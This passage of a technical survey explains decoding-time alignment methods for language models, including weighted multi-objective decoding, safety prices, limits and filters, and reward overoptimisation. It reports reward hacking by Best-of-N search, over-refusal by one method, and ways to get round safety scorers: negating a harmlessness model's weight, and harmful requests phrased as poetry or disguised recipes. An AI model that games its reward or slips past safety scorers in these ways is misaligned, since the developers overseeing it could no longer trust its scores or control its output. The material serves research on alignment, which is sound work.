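Swiss-Knife is also slow. It generates 2.13 tokens per second with three scorers and 4.83 with one, compared with 24.5 for the unsteered model.

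### Mixing models instead of scores

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), described in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), combines several language models instead of using separate scorers. Each model has already been trained for one objective, with a penalty for moving away from the same original model. At each step, the decoder takes the probability each model gives a candidate token, raises it to the power of that model's weight, and multiplies the results. It then picks the token with the highest product.

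The reason for multiplying comes from the tilt. If training worked perfectly, the probability of an answer under the model for objective i is

original probability × exp(scoreᵢ / β) / Zᵢ.

Raise each model's probability to the power wᵢ and multiply. If the weights add up to 1, the result is proportional to

original probability × exp((w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …) / β),

which is the ideal tilt for the weighted sum of the scores. A developer can therefore change the weights without training a new model. As with other tilts, applying it one token at a time is only approximate, which Shi and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

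Multiplying the models' probabilities lets either model nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. Suppose a helpfulness model gives "Mix" a probability of 0.60 and "Never" 0.05, while a safety model gives them 0.001 and 0.50. With equal weights, applied as exponents of 0.5, the products are 0.024 for "Mix" and 0.158 for "Never". Averaging the probabilities would instead put "Mix" slightly ahead.

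Shi and colleagues used MOD to combine three 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. At equal weights, the average of the three rewards was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for Rewarded Soups, a gain of 12.8%. MOD did better in seven of the ten mixed settings, but Rewarded Soups did better in three of the four where helpfulness had a weight of at least 0.4. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.8 while lowering the weight on harmlessness from 0.8 to 0.1 increased the helpfulness reward from −0.65 to 1.60 and reduced the harmlessness reward from 1.42 to −0.84. These scores came from the same reward models used to train the three language models, so they can't show whether people would find the answers better.

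Shi and colleagues mixed a coding model with two general chat models, one of them trained partly for safety, and found that results on standard tests depended heavily on the weights. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, up from 41.7 for the coding model alone, and toxic output fell from 5% to 0.6%. With equal weights, it scored only 22.0 on coding, lower than any of the three models by itself.

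Anyone who controls the weights can also reverse a model's effect by making its weight negative. When the researchers gave a model trained for harmlessness increasingly negative weights, the answers became steadily more harmful. In principle, a developer could get concise answers by giving a negative weight to a model trained to be wordy. Shi and colleagues trained such a model, but they report only mixing it at a positive weight, which made the answers slightly wordier than those of any single model.

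In the Swiss-Knife test, MOD refused 66.6% of prompts, which explains its high safety score and low quality. Karmakar and colleagues attribute this to one objective dominating the others, but their detailed results suggest there may have been a problem with how they ran MOD. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOD and Rewarded Soups both reduce to the helpfulness model alone, so they should have performed about equally well if they used the same adapters. Instead, MOD scored 0.363 for quality in that setting, and Rewarded Soups scored 0.714. MOD's refusal rate therefore isn't good evidence against mixing models.

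### Following one scorer at a time

A decoder can avoid the problem of scale by using only one scorer for each answer. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained process reward models for several objectives. These models score the individual steps of an answer. At each step, the decoder samples five continuations and keeps the one the chosen scorer rates highest. The table shows results for maths problems and tutoring conversations about programming.

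| Scorer used | Maths: accuracy | Maths: engagement | Tutoring: accuracy | Tutoring: engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 51.3% | 64.0% | 33.8% |
| Accuracy | 76.3% | 47.2% | 71.3% | 26.6% |
| Engagement | 70.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 46.6% |

Steering for accuracy made the answers less engaging, but steering for engagement did not reduce accuracy. The tutoring figures come from trained scorers rather than students, so some of those gains may reflect the scorers' biases.

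How steering for one objective affects the others depends on how closely they are related. On general questions, steering for helpfulness alone raised the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.67, honesty from 0.30 to 0.41 and truthfulness from 0.19 to 0.28. Helpfulness and honesty had a correlation of 0.72 in these data, although they disagreed on 24% of samples. Safety and conciseness would probably conflict with helpfulness more often than honesty does, since a refusal scores well on both but poorly on helpfulness.

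Shen and colleagues didn't combine several process reward models during decoding, but they did test an equally weighted sum of standardised rewards in a training run. Helpfulness rose to 0.68, but honesty fell from 0.30 to 0.29 and truthfulness from 0.19 to 0.15. Putting rewards on the same scale therefore doesn't guarantee that all of them improve. If one is easier to raise than the others, a model can increase the sum by raising that one while the others fall.

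The same paper describes a method related to MOD that needs less computation. One language model has a separate output layer for each objective, and the decoder takes a weighted average of their outputs before turning them into probabilities. Using two output layers adds 13% to the running time. However, the weights had little effect. On maths problems, moving all the weight from accuracy to engagement lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 72.7% and raised engagement from 86.7% to 88.4%. Training had already raised engagement for both output layers well above the original model's score of about 50%.

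### Trade-offs that a weighted sum can't reach

An answer is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. If the decoder chooses an answer that isn't Pareto-optimal, it could have improved at least one score without lowering the others. Choosing the answer with the highest weighted sum of scores always gives a Pareto-optimal answer if the weights are positive, but some Pareto-optimal answers can't be chosen this way with any weights.

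To see why, assume the answers about cleaning products have all passed a safety check, so only conciseness and helpfulness matter. Add a medium-length answer, E, with 0.40 for conciseness and 0.75 for helpfulness. E is more concise than A and more helpful than C, so it is Pareto-optimal. It may also be the answer many people want.

| Share of the weight on conciseness | Winner | Conciseness | Helpfulness |
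|---|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | A | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 23% to 78% | C | 0.775 | 0.70 |
| Above 78% | B | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| None | E | 0.40 | 0.75 |

As the weight on conciseness rises, the winner changes directly from A to C. On a graph of the two scores, a straight line from A to C passes above E, at a helpfulness of 0.81. A weighted sum can select only candidates on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the plotted points, and E lies inside it. Karmakar and colleagues prove that standardising scores within a batch doesn't change which candidates can be selected, only which weights select them.

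Choosing randomly between A and C solves this only on average. A decoder that returned A 56% of the time and C 44% would, on average, match E's conciseness and exceed its helpfulness, but each person would still get either the long answer or the very short one.

A developer can select answer E directly with a rule that doesn't sum the scores. One option is a hard limit, such as choosing the most helpful answer that scores at least 0.3 for conciseness. Another is a curved reward that is highest at a moderate length.

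Peysakhovich and Berman show how to steer a model with such rewards during decoding. They train a model to write outputs with specified attributes. The decoder then samples combinations of attributes and computes the reward for each. At every step, it measures how conditioning the model on each combination changes the probability of each candidate token. It then makes tokens that lead towards high-reward combinations more likely and those that lead towards low-reward ones less likely. A new reward function needs no training, but each sampled combination requires another pass through the model at every step.

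The experiments were on molecules, not chat answers. They tested 24 reward functions, some of which set targets, such as keeping a molecule's weight near 400 while minimising another property. The steered model earned rewards similar to those from many steps of reinforcement learning, and its outputs stayed varied. The simpler approach of working out the ideal combination of properties and asking the model for it usually did better. It did worse on four of the functions because they rewarded a high value of one property and a low value of another that normally rises with it. Asking for a thorough answer in very few words could fail for the same reason.

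### Putting the objectives in order

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. A lexicographic rule prevents this because the decoder ranks candidates by the most important score and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

Applied strictly to the cleaning example with safety first, this rule picks the refusal because 0.99 is higher than 0.97, and it ignores the other scores. Continuous scores almost never tie, so the rule needs a tolerance. If the developer treats every safety score above 0.95 as equally good, A and B remain and C is eliminated. A then wins if helpfulness comes next, while the refusal wins if conciseness does. Among the rules considered here, only safety within a tolerance, then helpfulness, then conciseness reliably ranks the complete answer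 first without tuning weights, though the result depends on the developer's cutoff.

No published decoding study seems to have tested such an ordering with safety and conciseness, so the evidence comes from training. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a simple version as a baseline for labelling pairs of answers. The more helpful answer counts as better if both are harmless, and the safer one counts as better otherwise.

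*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* tests the idea on competition maths, ranking correctness first, the quality of the reasoning second and conciseness last. It trains specialist models for the different objectives, then uses them to teach a single student model. For each solution the student writes, the method finds the first objective that the solution fails to meet and uses the specialist for that objective to correct it. The conciseness specialist therefore corrects only solutions that already meet the correctness and reasoning objectives.

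The paper compares the ordered method with a weighted sum of standardised rewards. With equal weights, the average solution shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. Giving correctness 25 times the weight of each other reward brought accuracy back up to 70.0% and average length to 13,300 tokens. The ordered method reached 74.5% accuracy, about the same as the specialist in correct reasoning, and achieved 47% of the conciseness specialist's improvement. The order itself seems to matter. Without the ordered method's extra step for resolving conflicts between specialists, the student kept 95% of the accuracy gain when the order determined which specialist taught each solution, compared with 30% when the specialist was chosen at random.

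A decoder would have to rank answers first by estimated correctness, and the gate on conciseness would also need such an estimate. A wrong answer with a high estimate could therefore win regardless of its other scores.

Objectives near the bottom of a long list may also improve too little. With four specialists and five objectives, the student kept 91% of the gain in accuracy and 89% of the gain in correct reasoning. Its scores for checking its work and for avoiding dead ends, third and fourth on the list, were slightly below those of the model it started from. The student still kept 28% of the gain in conciseness, which was last on the list, perhaps because the specialist in correct reasoning also wrote somewhat shorter solutions than the starting model.

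## Should safety be a price, a limit or a filter?

With a weighted sum, the developer has to decide in advance how much helpfulness is worth how much harm, but it is often easier to say how much harm is acceptable. Researchers have built decoders around an acceptable level of harm in three ways. A price subtracts a multiple of each answer's harm score from its reward, and the developer chooses the multiple so that the average harm score meets a target. A limit rules out any answer whose harm score exceeds a set amount. A filter removes tokens that are likely to lead to an unsafe ending and otherwise leaves the base model alone.

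### Finding the right price

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, treats safety as a price. Its method, LARA, scores each answer by

reward − λ × cost,

where the cost comes from a model trained on comparisons of harmfulness. This is still a weighted sum, but the developer sets a budget τ for the average cost, and LARA works out λ from it.

The problem is to maximise expected reward − β × KL divergence while keeping the expected cost at or below τ. To solve it, add λ × (τ − expected cost) to the objective, with λ at zero or above. The added term becomes a penalty once the expected cost exceeds the budget. For any fixed λ, the best distribution is then the tilt with reward − λ × cost as the score, and the objective reaches the value

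g(λ) = average over prompts of β log Z(λ) + λτ,

where Z(λ) is the average of exp((reward − λ × cost) / β) over the base model's answers.

For every λ, g(λ) is at least as high as the best value that any distribution within the budget can reach, because the added term can't be negative for such a distribution. If some distribution keeps the expected cost strictly below τ, the minimum of g equals that best value. We can then solve the dual problem, which is to find the single number λ that minimises g, instead of searching over all possible distributions of answers.

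The slope of g is τ minus the expected cost of the tilted answers, so at the minimum the expected cost equals the budget τ, unless λ = 0 already satisfies the budget. The slope changes with λ at a rate equal to the average variance of the cost divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so the expected cost never rises as λ increases. Raising λ moves probability towards low-cost answers because it shrinks the weights of high-cost answers more.

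Suppose the base model is equally likely to write a risky answer, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or a careful one, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. The expected cost is then the share of risky answers. With β = 1, it is 73% when λ is 0, 50% when λ is 1, 27% when λ is 2 and 12% when λ is 3. If the budget is 25%, a binary search for λ between 0 and 4 tries 2, which is too low, then 3 and 2.5, which are higher than necessary, and converges to about 2.1. A quarter of the answers are still risky at that value, because the budget limits only the average cost.

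To calibrate λ on real text, the researchers took 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails and had the base model write 20 answers to each. For every λ it tries, the search reweights these stored answers instead of generating new ones. New users may ask different questions, so they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. This took about two minutes. They also prove a bound on the calibration error, but one of its terms grows exponentially with the size of the scores relative to β. With 20 answers per prompt, the bound is too loose to be useful unless the scores are small compared with β.

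The table shows how λ depends on the budget when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model uses Best-of-20. More negative costs mean safer answers.

| Budget for average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

The safety weight λ rises steeply as the required average safety approaches the highest level that selection from this base model can achieve. A developer can treat a very high λ as a warning that the base model rarely writes anything safe enough, and that more selection won't help much.

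The researchers chose a budget of −4 for Llama, which gives a λ of about 0.6, and a budget of 0.8 for a Qwen model of the same size, which gives a λ of 2.0. Llama's budget is stricter because its answers already had a low cost, so the budgets reflect what each model could achieve rather than a common standard of acceptable harm.

### What the price achieved

A comparison of LARA with other methods used 1,024 BeaverTails prompts and a separate pair of models to score helpfulness and harmfulness. For Llama, Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ gave the best balance of any decoding method. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Fine-tuning with Safe RLHF did better still. Without a safety penalty, Best-of-20 chose very harmful answers. Raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 made the answers less helpful with little gain in safety.

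Using the same score token by token worked much worse. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q produced answers that were less harmful but also less helpful than the unsteered model's. The derivation covers only sampling whole answers, so at token level the calibrated λ is a reasonable guess but doesn't guarantee that the average cost meets the budget. Best-of-N also only approximates the tilt, but it met every achievable budget in the table above.

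GPT-4o-mini's ratings of Best-of-20, by contrast, hardly changed whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2.0. Across all the methods and settings, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings was 0.73 for GPT and 0.13 for the separate scoring models. The researchers conclude that GPT mostly judges a single overall quality, so its ratings can't show a trade-off between the two, and they recommend relying on the scoring models.

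That is a plausible explanation, but the correlation doesn't show which judge is closer to human judgments. Some methods may really have been better on both counts. The scoring models also come from the research group that made BeaverTails, the dataset used to train LARA's own reward and cost models, so the two sets of models may share some errors. Human ratings of the same answers would help settle this. Until then, studies that use one language model to judge both qualities may miss some of steering's gains or losses.

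### Charging only for harm above a limit

A price keeps rewarding extra safety even when an answer is already safe enough. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids this in Best-of-N by using the score

reward − λ × max(0, cost − d),

which charges only for cost above a limit d. The table compares the two scores on three made-up answers, with λ = 1 and d = 0.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Ordinary price | Charge above the limit |
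|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Helpful and careful | 5 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Refusal | 1 | −6 | 7 | 1 |

The ordinary price selects the refusal because the refusal is much safer than it needs to be. The penalty for exceeding the limit selects the careful answer. But a risky answer with a reward of 8 would still beat it, by 6 points to 5, so d is a strict limit only if λ is very large. With ten candidates per prompt, the paper reports over 90% safe answers, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. The candidates apparently came from a model that had already received the paper's own safety training, so it is hard to tell how much the selection contributed.

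Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) also argue for stopping at "safe enough" in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*. They borrow the idea of satisficing from Herbert Simon, who observed in 1956 that people often look for an acceptable option instead of the best one. To check that the idea applies to safety, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so pushing scores further above −12 could make few more answers harmless.

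The SITAlign decoder maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected value of each of the others above a set threshold. The solution again tilts the base model's distribution at each token by a weighted sum of value functions. LARA finds one λ for all prompts, whereas SITAlign estimates new weights at every token. If the base model's likely continuations already meet the harmlessness threshold, the weight on harmlessness should be zero, so decoding can optimise for helpfulness.

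Solving for the weights exactly would take too long, so SITAlign approximates them with a formula. It estimates the values by completing the answer from each of ten candidate tokens, as Transfer-Q does. Even with exact weights and values, each threshold would apply to an average over possible next tokens, so a single answer could still fall below it.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, SITAlign's answers won or tied on helpfulness 22.3% more often than those of MOD, which multiplies the probabilities of several models. MOD's answers scored higher on harmlessness, so some of this gain comes from trading safety for helpfulness, as intended. The limit was also loose, since it allowed GPT-4 to rate the steered answer as more harmful than the baseline's in up to half of the comparisons. GPT-4 also judged helpfulness, so its ratings may have the same problem that LARA found with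 GPT-4o-mini.

### A safety budget for each answer

InferenceGuard, a decoder from Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aims to keep every answer within a limit. It gives each answer a safety budget d and tracks how much is left. A cost model scores the partial answer at every token, and the remaining budget z is updated by

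z after the token = (z before the token − cost of the token) / γ.

The experiments use a discount factor γ of 0.999, which is close enough to 1 to ignore here. With a budget of 10, a sentence that uses 6 leaves 4. If the next sentence uses 5, the answer is over budget, and adding safety advice afterwards cannot bring it back within budget. Any answer that runs out of budget gets an infinite penalty.

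The guarantee follows from this penalty. A decoder with any chance of producing an over-budget answer has an infinite expected penalty. So if the best possible decoder has a finite expected penalty, it must stay within budget with probability one, or "almost surely".

This depends on several assumptions. Token costs must not be negative, or an answer could go over budget and recover. The base model must also be able to answer every prompt within the budget. Most importantly, the theorem is about the best possible decoder, which InferenceGuard only approximates. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches among 128 sampled continuations, in blocks of 32 tokens. A 0.7-billion-parameter critic uses the base model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will be within budget. If every continuation fails, InferenceGuard samples again, avoiding the tokens that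 the failed continuations used at the same positions. If the last attempt fails too, it continues with what it has sampled, although an operator could substitute a refusal instead.

The experiments test safety as a price and as a limit, using the same search methods for both. The table shows results on PKU-SafeRLHF for Alpaca-7B, a model with no safety training.

| Search | Safety rule | Average reward | Average cost | Answers within budget |
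|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29% |
| Best-of-500 | Price, λ = 5 | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52% |
| Best-of-500 | Budget | 7.78 | 0.42 | 66% |
| Beam search, 256 candidates | Price, λ = 5 | 6.69 | −1.28 | 52% |
| Beam search, 256 candidates | Budget | 8.69 | 0.55 | 62% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | Budget | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91% |

With the same search, using a price gave a lower average cost, but using a limit gave more reward and kept more answers within the limit. With a price, the search gives up some reward to make safe answers safer, which lowers the average cost without bringing more answers within the limit. Ji and colleagues didn't calibrate the price, λ, as LARA does, but doubling it in Best-of-500 raised the share of answers within the limit only from 52% to 54%.

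InferenceGuard kept 91% of answers within the limit, compared with 29% for the unsteered model, but the theorem implies that almost all should have been. On Beaver-7B, which had already had safety training, InferenceGuard kept all answers within the limit, compared with 76% without steering. However, the same cost model steered the decoder and evaluated the answers, so another judge might have found violations. The cost model also gives some negative scores, as the averages in the table show, so the theorem applies only if the decoder counts those as zero. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks for future work.

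A budget that only shrinks can also penalise long answers. If the cost model gave every ordinary token a cost of 0.05, a harmless answer would use up a budget of 10 after 200 tokens. The researchers noticed a similar problem when they added a safety price to ARGS. Most of its answers stayed within budget, but many were very short, and one about selling counterfeit goods stopped mid-sentence.

### The same rules for length

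A developer can limit length in the same way as harm, by counting tokens instead of measuring harm. Chehade and colleagues mention that a threshold could control verbosity, but they test only harmlessness, humour and faithfulness. A developer could ask for the most helpful answers with each at most 150 tokens long, or with an average length of 150 tokens.

The length limit per answer is easy to enforce, because the token count is exact and never goes down. Best-of-N can discard every candidate over 150 tokens. A decoder that works token by token would also need a forecast of the remaining length, such as one from Mudgal and colleagues' length scorer, or it could reach the limit before finishing the answer.

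Controlling the average works better for length than for safety. If the goal is to save computing or reading time, a short answer to an easy question can offset a long answer to a hard one, whereas a hundred harmless answers don't make up for one working bomb recipe. For length, LARA's calibration could find the penalty per token, λ, that gives an average of 150 tokens, so the developer wouldn't have to guess it.

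### Removing only the dangerous tokens

Prices and limits can change an answer that would have been fine without steering. Einbinder and colleagues, in their May 2026 paper on value-filtered decoding, try to avoid this. Their value function V is the probability that the base model would finish the partial answer safely. At each step, the decoder allows only tokens with V of at least c:

filtered probability = base probability / Z if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

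The filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that gives zero probability to tokens below the threshold c. If one token has a 99% chance of a safe ending and another has a 90% chance, and both are above c, the filter leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, while a tilt would favour the first.

The decoder draws a token from the base model and keeps it if it passes the filter. Otherwise, it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest V if none do. A small change in wording can redirect an answer. Asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, a Mistral model wrote that tampering with them "without permission" is illegal in most places, then gave step-by-step instructions. The filtered decoder wrote "without authorization" instead and advised against opening them.

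If V were exact and a partial answer's value were above c, removing next tokens with values below c could only raise the average chance of a safe ending. Any threshold above zero would also block every unsafe answer, because a finished answer has a value of either 1 or 0 and the filter would remove any token that completed an unsafe one. A higher threshold would only make the decoder turn away from unsafe answers sooner.

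### How many safe answers does the filter disturb?

An intervention is needless if the base model's answer would have ended safely but its value drops below c along the way. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, for prompts on which the base model has a probability p of answering safely,

share of safe answers disturbed ≤ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) / p).

Suppose every prompt has a 0.9 chance of a safe answer and c is 0.2. Of 1,000 answers, 900 will be safe and 100 unsafe. When the value of an answer drops below 0.2, it has less than a 20% chance of ending safely, so for each safe answer that the filter disturbs, it must also catch at least four unsafe ones. There are only 100 unsafe answers, so it can disturb at most 25 safe ones, or about 2.8% of the 900. (The published proof uses Ville's inequality, which limits how often a fair game can reach a large payoff.)

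The bound loosens quickly as the threshold rises.

| Threshold c | Most safe answers disturbed, p = 0.9 | Most safe answers disturbed, p = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 100% |

The last column uses the share of safe answers in the researchers' PKU-SafeRLHF calibration set. At a threshold of 0.8, the bound in that column exceeds 100%, so it is useless. The guarantee is most informative for a base model that is already fairly safe.

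The argument holds only if, when V is 0.2, one answer in five ends safely. A learned value may not meet this condition. If the classifier outputs 0.2 for partial answers that would end safely 60% of the time, the filter will disturb many more safe answers than the formula allows. The researchers' classifier, a small network that reads the base model's hidden states, ranked answers well, but its average calibration error was between 13% and 20%, depending on the dataset and the position in the answer.

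They therefore set the threshold, c, from data. They collect safe answers that the base model produced without steering and record the lowest value the classifier gave at any point in each one. They then set c as high as possible while keeping the share of these lowest values that fall below it to at most a chosen α, minus a small margin. With 860 safe answers and an α of 0.05, at most 42 may fall below c. The resulting guarantee holds for any classifier, however bad, as long as future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. But a bad classifier forces a lower threshold, which lets more unsafe text through.

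### What the filter achieved

The table shows how α affected a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF prompts. A Llama model judged harmlessness and helpfulness. Without steering, 84% of the answers were harmless.

| α | Answers left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 90% | 48% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 94% | 45% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96% | 43% |
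| 0.85 | 13% | 96% | 42% |

The share of safe answers that the filter disturbed stayed close to α, as guaranteed. But when it disturbed only 5% of them, it had no measurable effect on safety. Raising harmlessness by ten percentage points meant disturbing nearly half of the safe answers. Most of this trade-off comes from the classifier's errors, since it would almost disappear with exact values. Helpfulness fell partly because the judge counted an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when the user asked for help with a crime.

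The strongest result in the paper is on PKU-SafeRLHF, where 93.5% of the filter's answers were harmless, compared with 79.5% for Controlled Decoding and 76% without steering. However, the filter was at its most aggressive setting, an α of 0.85, which Einbinder and colleagues advise against, while Controlled Decoding was at its weakest, a weight of 0.2. Since V lies between 0 and 1, that weight can favour one token over another by a factor of at most 1.22. The researchers chose these settings to match the methods' targets for average safety, in a test of how errors in V affect each method. Across a range of settings on the same dataset, the filter offered no better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than the other methods, though its answers stayed much closer to the base model's.

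In theory, the filter should tolerate errors in V well because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold, while in a tilt every error shifts the probabilities. This advantage disappears if many tokens have values near the threshold. The test added random noise to V at five levels, including none, on three datasets. The filter's answers were more harmless than Controlled Decoding's in 14 of the 15 comparisons. At the highest noise level on PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's harmless share fell to 87.5%, while Controlled Decoding's stayed at 79.5%. Controlled Decoding's weight of 0.2 also gives noise little influence, so these results mostly show that the filter was still useful with a noisy classifier.

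The Llama model that judged the answers had also labelled the classifier's training data, so the classifier was trained to match its judge's labels. The researchers checked 280 of the judge's safety labels and agreed with 91% of them. Some of the filter's interventions made answers less safe. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model began with a warning and gave a safe answer. After the filter changed a few words of the warning, the model went on to describe how to make a Molotov cocktail.

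### Choosing between the promises

The three treatments make different promises, so a developer can't choose between them on a single safety score.

| Treatment | What the developer sets | What it promises | What the promise requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (LARA) | Average cost | Costly answers are balanced by cheap ones | Sampling whole answers, and prompts like those used for calibration |
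| Limit (InferenceGuard) | Highest cost per answer | Almost no answer exceeds the limit | Costs that are never negative, and an ideal search |
| Filter (value-filtered decoding) | Share of safe answers it may disturb | Few needless changes | Prompts like those used for calibration |

A price suits harms that add up, such as mild rudeness, where an operator cares about the overall level. A limit suits harms where even one bad answer is too many. The filter suits a base model that people already like and that only occasionally goes wrong, but it guarantees only that it will disturb few safe answers, so it may still miss unsafe ones. A developer could combine them, for example by discarding answers that exceed a strict limit for weapons instructions and then applying a price for rudeness to the rest.

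Each guarantee applies to safety as the scorer measures it. If a cost model gives a disguised bomb recipe a low cost, LARA will barely penalise it and InferenceGuard will treat it as within budget. The recipe may then receive a higher reward than a harmless answer because it does what the user asked.

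## Why does more optimisation against a proxy eventually hurt?

A decoder that searches hard enough for high scores will eventually find answers that the scorer overrates. Even small random errors can cause this. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and both are normally distributed across answers with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the averages for the answer that Best-of-N returns, where zero is the average over all answers.

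| N | Score | True quality | Error | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.55 |

The proxy's errors average zero over all answers but above zero over the selected answers, because a positive error makes an answer more likely to be selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

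The last column shows how far Best-of-N moves from the base model. Rank the base model's answers by score and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. Best-of-N makes that answer N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers gives

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound. For example, if the base model always writes the same answer, the true divergence is zero for any N. The bound grows slowly with N, and going from 16 candidates to 256 adds only 2.7.

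### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

The table shows their "regressional" form, in which selecting for a noisy score also selects for noise. True quality still rises with N, but by less than the score does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a high score. In the table, halving each score gives the right estimate of quality. This corrects the developer's expectations, but it doesn't change which answer the decoder chooses, because the ranking stays the same. The choice can change only if some scores get a larger discount than others.

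In the "extremal" form, selection reaches answers unlike those the scorer rated accurately. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Quality can then fall as the score rises. Suppose 79% of a base model's answers are ordinary, with a quality of 5, and 20% are good, with a quality of 8. The reward model scores all of these correctly. The other 1% are bad, with a quality of 2, but the reward model gives them a 10. They are in an odd style that was absent from its training data.

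| N | Bad answer chosen | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.65 | 5.57 |
| 4 | 4% | 6.91 | 6.60 |
| 16 | 15% | 8.23 | 7.04 |
| 64 | 47% | 8.95 | 5.15 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.85 | 2.46 |

Quality peaks at 7.15 with 11 candidates, but the proxy score keeps rising up to 256, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline in quality. Length collapse in training follows the same pattern, where the reward kept rising while answers shrank to almost nothing.

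The "adversarial" form arises when someone with other goals exploits the proxy's errors. A user who knows that a safety classifier misses harmful instructions written as poetry can ask for a poem, and the overrated answers may then make up most of the candidates instead of 1%. Testing a scorer on ordinary prompts won't reveal this. The fourth form, "causal", arises from changing the proxy directly. If informative answers tend to be long, a decoder can make answers longer without making them more informative.

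### The first measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how true quality rises and then falls as optimisation against a proxy increases. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

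With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the results:

Best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = a/(2b) for Best-of-N and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, Best-of-N peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 candidates. Sixteen candidates give 90% of the peak gain. Because the curve is flat near its top, a developer who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by stopping early.

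Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N curve using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards. A larger base model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. They attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mostly to extremal errors, because ordinary noise alone would never cause it to drop.

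Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than Best-of-N for the same gain, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation across the two methods. Adding a KL penalty during training worked like stopping early. It didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The experiment also doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want.

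Another training study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the over-optimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove over-optimisation in these methods and may have made it worse.

### Why the largest errors matter more than the average one

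In the example with the odd writing style, the reward model scores 99% of answers correctly, and its root-mean-square error is 0.8. A reward model whose errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 would have the same average squared error, but Best-of-256 would return an answer with a quality of 8 almost every time, instead of averaging 2.46. A good answer beats an ordinary one by three points, and these errors are seldom large enough to close that gap.

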